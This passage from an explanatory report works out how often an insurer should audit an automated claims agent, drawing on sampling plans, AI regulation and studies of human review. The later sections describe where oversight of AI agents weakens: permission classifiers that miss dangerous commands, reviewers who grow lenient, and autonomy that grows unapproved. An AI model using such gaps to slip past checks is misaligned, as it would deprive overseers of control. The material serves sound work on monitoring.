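This gives about 188 checks a week. If the losses grow four times as fast, the number rises by only 59%, to about 300, because halving the delay now cuts the loss by three quarters. Waiting 13 weeks for outcomes here would cost about $4.2 million per fault.

The cube-root formula gives slightly too few checks. The number of checks before an alarm varies a lot by chance, and when losses accelerate, a late alarm adds more loss than an early one prevents. Allowing for this variation raises the best number of checks to about 210. A fault whose error rate also starts small would take even longer to detect.

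### Rare catastrophes

Now suppose one decision in 500,000 is a mistake that costs $5 million, such as a badly mishandled liability claim. The insurer makes about one a year. These mistakes cost an average of $100,000 a week, four times as much as all its ordinary errors. But if the insurer checks 178 random decisions a week, it has less than a 2% chance of checking one of these mistakes in a year. The $500 average loss probably leaves them out too, unless the insurer calculated it in a year with such a mistake.

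Deming's rule handles rare, large losses better than sampling does. Suppose only 200 claims a week are large enough to cause a $5 million loss, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so. Reviewing one of these claims is then worth $500 on average and costs $40, so checking all 200 costs $8,000 a week.

The error rate of one in 10,000 is the weak point because nobody can measure it in advance, but the insurer doesn't need to know it precisely. For a $5 million loss, a $40 check breaks even at an error rate of one in 125,000. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the insurer would need about 375,000 reviews without an error. It will never have that many large claims, so it should review all of them unless it has some other strong reason to trust the system.

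### Harm that can't be undone

A spot check after the decision can limit how often a system repeats a mistake, and can sometimes correct the mistake, but it can't restore a deleted archive or give a patient back the weeks lost while an insurer wrongly refused treatment. Even at the best rate of 178 checks a week, the fault the checks are meant to catch produces about 740 extra wrong decisions before they raise an alarm.

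If those decisions do serious harm, it may be more sensible to limit their number than to put a price on each one. The insurer needs 525 checks a week to keep the average number of extra wrong decisions before the alarm to about 250. Keeping that number to 25 takes 5,250 checks a week, which is more than half of all its claims and costs $210,000. At that rate, it makes more sense to check the dangerous decisions before the system acts on them.

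Checking first delays everyone, including the large majority whose decisions were right. Say a family needs temporary housing after a fire, and a two-day review costs the insurer $40 and the family $100. If a wrong decision would do $5,000 of harm, counting the family's cost raises the break-even error rate in Deming's rule from 0.8% to 2.8%. The insurer can often avoid choosing between a delay and an unchecked decision by making the first step reversible, for example by paying for two nights in a hotel while somebody reviews the claim. Reviewers also have to decide the case afresh. A doctor who approves a faulty AI draft unedited, as many did in the experiment with patient messages, has delayed the message without making it safer.

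### Who bears the errors

A more basic objection to these formulas is that they add up losses without accounting for who suffers them. If the system wrongly refuses a $500 claim and the claimant gives up, the insurer's accounts show a gain. An insurer that counted only its own losses would conclude that this kind of fault is profitable and that looking for it wastes money.

L has to include the claimant's loss. People will disagree about its size, since being $500 short may make one claimant miss a rent payment and barely affect another. This disagreement matters less than it seems because the audit rate depends on the square root of L. If one manager puts the loss at $500 and another at $2,000, their audit rates differ only by a factor of two.

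Counting everyone's losses still doesn't protect small groups. Suppose 200 of the insurer's weekly claims are in Spanish and the system starts getting 20% of them wrong. That adds about 39 errors a week and raises the overall error rate from 0.5% to 0.9%, which is within the tolerated 1%, so a chart of all claims would probably never raise an alarm. A separate chart for Spanish-language claims, with the same 1% limit, would detect the problem after about 16 checks. Ten checks a week would find it in under two weeks and cost $400 a week.

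The insurer has fair reasons to limit the number of groups it charts, but not to rely on the average alone. Charting thirty groups would cost $12,000 a week, nearly as much as its whole plan at the best audit rate, and each new chart adds its own false alarms. Checks reserved for small groups might also prevent more errors if used elsewhere. The insurer could start with people who are unlikely to appeal, because late outcomes will reveal least about them, and use the square-root rule for the rest of the budget.

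### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor each system's performance after its release, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Under the current Article 72, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this monitoring must be proportionate to the nature of the technology and the risks of the system. Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's lifetime, but the article sets no sample size, audit rate or maximum detection delay.

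The original Act required the European Commission to prescribe a template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. It also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

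The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so going by the text, it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. It probably has little practical effect yet, because it is meant to check compliance with requirements that the regulation has postponed.

Article 73 sets maximum times for reporting serious incidents: 15 days in general, ten if someone has died, and two for widespread infringements and certain other incidents. The time runs from when the provider or the company using the system becomes aware of the incident. A provider that never looks for silent errors therefore won't trigger these deadlines, and only the monitoring duty addresses that failure to look.

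US bank regulators prescribe even less. In April 2026, the three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on faulty or misused models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring the model while it is in use. How often a bank reports on its monitoring depends on the type of model, the available data and the model's materiality, which reflects its purpose and importance to the bank's decisions. The guidance sets no sample size and isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI.

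In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework mainly about generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks, so it can't oblige them to make a particular number of checks. But it suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. A bank may classify risk by those consequences, how much it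 lets the system do and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

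## Adjusting audits as a system gains autonomy

Suppose the insurer lets its system pay claimants, email repair shops, ask for missing documents and close files, as well as decide claims. People now see its work only if something goes wrong. The insurer can measure what changes when people step back, though not autonomy itself, and see how each change affects the square-root rule. That rule gives the best number of weekly checks as √(λ × D × m / k), where λ is the number of faults a week, D is the weekly loss from a fault, m is the number of checks needed for an alarm and k is the cost of a check.

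### What changes when people step back

Small error rates add up when an agent takes many actions before a person looks. If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of going wrong, a 20-step job contains at least one mistake 9.5% of the time. An early mistake also costs more when the agent builds on it, as when it misreads a policy, then orders a repair and pays the deposit. If this raises the average loss from $500 to $2,000, D quadruples and the best number of checks doubles, from 178 a week to 355.

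D also depends on whether a payment can be reversed. The insurer can cancel a payment that is still in a queue, but it may never recover one that has reached the wrong account. If it used to recover half of its losses and now recovers none, D doubles and the best number of checks rises by 41%.

Staff who handle claims for other reasons notice errors too. A clerk who posts the letters may see three odd refusals in one morning and tell someone. No budget lists these incidental checks, so their loss is easy to overlook when the job disappears. Suppose staff would find a fault after w weeks on average, with the same chance every week. Random checks find it at a rate of about a/m a week and staff at a rate of 1/w, and the best number of checks becomes:

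a = √(λ × D × m / k) − m / w

If w is five weeks, the staff's attention replaces 105 of the 178 checks needed each week, so the insurer needs to buy only 73. Once those jobs are gone, it needs to buy all 178. The insurer can estimate w from its records of who first reported past faults.

Copies of one model all repeat the same error at once. Ten regional offices that each handle 1,000 claims a week could run separate systems or share one model. If every system, shared or separate, develops one fault a year, average losses are the same in both cases, but the shared model's fault costs ten times as much a week. It is also much easier to find, because the insurer can pool checks from all ten offices. The shared model needs 178 checks a week in total. The separate systems need 56 each, or about 560 in total, and that many checks would cost more than waiting for outcomes.

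Using copies of the same system therefore makes auditing cheaper, but it also means one fault can affect every office at once. An insurer that couldn't survive such a fault should buy more checks than the square-root rule gives, because the rule only minimizes average cost.

### When reviews get more expensive

A reviewer can decide a claim again for $40. The record of an agent's work may contain dozens of emails, lookups and payments, and reading it might cost $160. This lowers the best number of checks:

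| Change | Best number of checks a week | Weeks to detect a fault | Total cost a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 3 | $14,200 |
| Errors cost four times as much | 355 | 1.5 | $28,400 |
| Reviews cost four times as much | 89 | 6 | $28,400 |
| Both | 178 | 3 | $56,800 |

If autonomy only makes the record harder to read, each review costs more and the insurer should check less. Faults then run for longer in the systems that people find hardest to understand. At $400 a review, the best checking plan costs about $45,000 a week, compared with $31,250 for waiting 13 weeks for outcomes, so on cost alone the insurer would stop checking.

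This answer is a sign that the system has more autonomy than its operator can afford to check. The operator can then make verification cheaper or reduce the autonomy. When errors cost four times as much, bringing the review cost back down from $160 to $40 saves $28,400 a week, which would pay for a lot of software. For example, the agent could attach the relevant policy clause and document to every payment, so that reviewers start from those. Reducing autonomy lowers D instead. The insurer could hold large payments for two days, or limit how much the agent can pay without approval.

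Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that verification is becoming the main constraint on the whole economy. In their model, cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. The two costs divide work into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
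|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Simple windscreen claims probably belong in the safe industrial zone. An agent that negotiates injury settlements over several months could be in the runaway risk zone, where a company may profit from unverified work while other people bear some of the harm. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink, because automating junior work removes the practice that turns juniors into experts. They warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots.

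This is a theoretical model, and its weakest assumption is that verification will continue to depend on human time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a machine checked better than people did. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask its user for permission before many of its actions. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89.0%. People caught only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

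Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had none of their own work at risk. The software developer Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. A command is also much quicker to judge than a claim. Whether an agent applied the right exclusion depends on the whole file, so the insurer can't assume a classifier would do as well on claims.

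Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes giving each task an "agentic autonomy budget" with three parts: money, risk and human attention. The operator picks the plan that maximizes:

expected value − λ × cost − μ × expected loss from failure − ν × human attention

The operator chooses the weights λ, μ and ν (this λ is unrelated to the fault rate), and some security rules apply whatever the score. Bhati also defines a "verification tax", the cost of testing, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the work. A low tax may mean that the agent is good or that nobody is checking it properly. Both proposals are still untested, but treating attention as a separate budget is useful because reviewers' hours can run out before the money does.

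Suppose the insurer's reviewers have 100 hours a week and each agent record takes two hours. They can do 50 reviews. Solving the square-root rule for D shows how much autonomy that supports:

D = a² × k / (λ × m)

If each review costs $160 and one fault occurs a year, 50 checks are enough only if a fault costs no more than about $40,000 a week. A fault currently costs $125,000 a week. Until it can hire reviewers or make reviews faster, the insurer should let the agent act alone only on claims that make up about a third of the total potential loss.

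### How well people review agents

Better displays can make reviews faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web and runs code. In the first, participants used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps with summaries. Together, participants and the agent made errors in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 calculations of savings on aquarium passes. One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that listed three items in the cart, when there were only two.

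The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished job. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organized around the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The samples were small, so these effect sizes are rough. For the insurer, a display like this would lower k but leave the catch rate about the same, and it could make reviewers' confidence a worse guide to which reviews need a second look.

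Reviewers may also become more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents, using 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Approval rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient about all code.

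The agents may have improved, since all four of the main ones received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues think habit is the more likely explanation because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is good, so this doesn't settle the question. Without an independent measure of quality, such as blinded spot checks, an operator can't tell whether the agent has improved or the reviewers have become less careful.

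Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence that attention declines, because the company knew which commands were dangerous. Testers caught about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Plans may need changing more often, but the difference also suggests that people pay more attention to a few requests about important decisions than to a stream of small ones.

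Users also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, reports a share above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. These users also had a higher interruption rate, about 9% compared with 5% for newer users. Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and intervene when something looks wrong. People who had bad experiences may also have left before reaching 750 sessions.

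An agent can gain autonomy without any manager approving it. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. The insurer should measure autonomy by counting in its logs how many actions the agent takes between human decisions, rather than relying on its written policy.

Another approach is to test whether the people who approve an agent's work understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for AI companies, where agents now write most of the code. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would pause any release that depends on the work until they could. After repeated failures, the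 team would lose its authority to release anything.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits give a chosen probability of finding at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The numbers come from the same formula as the insurer's clean checks, which is valid only if auditors choose the work at random and failures are independent. Independence is doubtful, because one overstretched team could fail on everything it produced, so the audits should cover many teams. Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget. If only 5% of the work would fail, 17 audits would find at least one failure 58% of the time, so a single failure justifies a closer look but doesn't show that the problem is widespread.

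The proposal also lets auditors choose some of the work by its risk, with a share chosen at random so that the company can follow trends. It is untested. An insurer could try a small version by picking one agent-handled claim a week and asking the manager who approved it to explain the payment.

### Earning a lower audit rate

Operators want to check less once a system has done well. The US military standard MIL-STD-105 allowed smaller samples for suppliers with a good record, but withdrew them after one rejected delivery. The Defense Department cancelled the standard in 1995 and recommends two replacements. The civilian standard ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 has very similar rules for switching between levels of inspection. MIL-STD-1916 also switches between levels, but accepts a delivery only if the sample has no defects.

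Clean checks show that a system is working now, but they are weak evidence of when it will next break. Under the square-root rule, halving the number of checks requires faults to be a quarter as frequent. For an insurer that started with a guess of one fault a year, that means one every four years. By the rule of three, it takes 12 years without a fault to show with 95% confidence that faults are that rare. An insurer that only wants the lowest average cost can accept weaker evidence. If it gives its starting guess as much weight as one year of experience, three years without a fault lower the estimate to one every four years, and the best number of checks falls from 178 to 89. Twelve insurers that use the same model can't gather this evidence sooner by combining their records, because they could all have the same fault at once.

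Skip-lot sampling leaves whole batches unchecked once a process has a good record. Suppose the insurer tests each week's claims with its plan of 221 checks and three allowed errors. After ten passes in a row, it tests only one week in four, chosen at random, and returns to weekly testing after a failure. At the ordinary error rate, it would test about 30% of weeks. This saves money in a factory where opening a crate or setting up a laboratory test has a fixed cost. The insurer has little reason to do it, because a fault could run for several weeks before the next test. It would do better to spread the same number of checks evenly across all weeks.

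Harold Dodge, one of the Bell engineers who developed acceptance sampling, published a plan in 1943 for products that arrive in a continuous stream. With one choice of settings, it works like this:

1. Check every case until 100 in a row are correct.
2. Then check a random one in 50.
3. At the first error, go back to checking every case.

If i is the required run of correct cases, f is the fraction checked afterwards and p is the error rate, the average share checked is:

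f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)ⁱ)

| | 0.5% error rate | 3% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average spell of full checking | 130 claims | 668 claims |
| Average spell of one-in-50 checking | 10,000 claims | 1,667 claims |
| Average share of claims checked | 3.3% | 30% |
| Cost a week | $13,000 | $120,000 |

When the fault starts during one-in-50 checking, the checks find an error after 1,667 claims on average, less than a day's work for the system. But they also find one about once a week when nothing is wrong, so a return to full checking is weak evidence of a fault. The length of the full-checking period is better evidence. It exceeds 300 claims about 2% of the time at the ordinary error rate, but 68% of the time at the feared rate.

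Dodge wanted to limit how many defects reached customers. If reviewers correct every error they find, then with these settings an average of at most about 2.1% of claims get through with errors, whatever the system's steady error rate. That is above the insurer's 1% limit. Checking every ordinary claim also costs more than it saves, even during the fault, so the insurer could step up to checking one in ten instead.

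The original plan suits irreversible actions better, because their errors can cost enough to justify full checking. But with only 200 such actions a week, checking one in 50 means four checks a week, and a 3% error rate would go unnoticed for about eight weeks. The insurer should therefore also set a weekly minimum number of checks.

Dodge's limit depends on a stable error rate. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, describes alternatives that keep the long-run average below a limit even when quality changes. The US Census Bureau used one to control clerical errors in coding and card punching. An inspector checks one random item from each block of k items and stops at the m-th error (m here is a count of errors). If that took at least N checks, the inspector starts again. If it took only n, staff check the next N − n blocks completely. The average share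 of errors left can't exceed:

(k − 1) / k × m / N

For a 1% limit, the insurer could set the block size at 50 claims, the error count at five and the threshold at 490 checks. During the feared fault, it would find the fifth error after about 167 checks and then have to check 323 blocks in full. Those 16,150 reviews would cost $646,000 and prevent about $242,000 of losses. Girshick also warns that a good long-run average can hide bad stretches. He suggests switching between a strict and a reduced sampling rate, which saves inspections when quality is good and makes results more consistent when it isn't.

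### What should reset the record

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that a track record applies only to one combination of model, prompts and surrounding software, and that changing any of them means the system's reliability has to be assessed again. The record also depends on the reviewer, because a lenient reviewer makes any system look good.

The insurer should return to heavy checking after:

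- a new model version, including one that the vendor installs without being asked
- new instructions, policy terms or surrounding software
- a new tool, such as the power to issue refunds
- a new kind of case, such as the first claims from another country
- evidence that reviewers have been missing errors

A new tool or kind of case needs its own record, but doesn't have to reset the others. Jarmak gives the example of an agent that has restarted a service hundreds of times without trouble. That history is no evidence that the agent can safely replace passwords and keys.

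Returning to full checking after each monthly update is affordable. Under Dodge's plan, each reset takes an average of 130 reviews at the ordinary error rate and costs $5,200, or about $1,200 a week. However, 100 correct claims in a row rule out only error rates above about 3%, so a subtler fault could go undetected through every reset.

### Fixed tiers and track records

Many operators use fixed tiers instead. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work shared between people and agents, gives an example policy. People fully review all work during a trial, all high-stakes work, and anything with confidence below 0.70. They spot-check work with confidence between 0.70 and 0.85, and skip or sample the rest. The protocol lets each operator set its own policy.

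Rules like these are easy to explain and audit, and a lucky run can't loosen them. But they don't respond when the system gets worse, and an operator that chose "skip" for the top tier would never find the system's confident errors. Someone also has to justify the cutoffs. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) does this with expert checks of pilot answers. It tests several release rules at once and picks the one that automates the most work while meeting a chosen error limit at a stated confidence level. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, even a single rule would need at least 299 checks of released answers. The guarantee covers only work like the pilot, so the insurer would still need to watch for new faults.

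Sending a case to a person doesn't make the result correct either. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates the reliability of the whole arrangement as:

share accepted automatically × its success rate + share reviewed × the reviewers' success rate

Suppose people review all 1,000 of the insurer's doubtful claims, of which 40 are wrong. If they catch 90% of errors and wrongly overturn 2% of correct decisions, they miss four errors and create about 19 new ones. The review costs $40,000 and reduces errors only from 40 to about 23.

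Under a track-record system, an agent gains autonomy one skill at a time. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) defines four levels, from only observing to acting alone. After the first level, promotion requires a person's approval and a correction rate (the share of outputs that a person had to correct) that is both low and below its level three review periods earlier. Demotion is automatic. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that few corrections may mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, and recommend planting errors to test for this.

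As written, their promotion rule can also block a system that is already very good, because a correction rate of zero can't fall further. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each test, and a language model scored the answers. The pilot tested the quality of the agent's work, so it provides no evidence on whether the rule promotes a system at the right time.

Thresholds for promotion are often guesses. Jarmak traces one suggested threshold, that people approve about 95% of an agent's proposals unchanged, to a single article with no measurements to support it. The insurer's system would usually pass that test even during the feared 3% fault. Jarmak also argues that some actions should always need a person's approval, because severe failures can be too rare for any local record to show that they won't happen. The insurer's $5 million liability mistakes are an example of such failures.

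The two approaches work best together, with stakes setting the limits on the audit rate and the track record moving it between them. However good the record, the insurer would keep reviewing every payment large enough to justify the $40 review, and every other kind of action would keep a minimum rate of random audits. Above that minimum, the rate for each kind of action could fall slowly as evidence accumulates. A named manager would have to approve each reduction, but an alarm, a failed planted case or a system update would raise the rate immediately, without anyone's approval.
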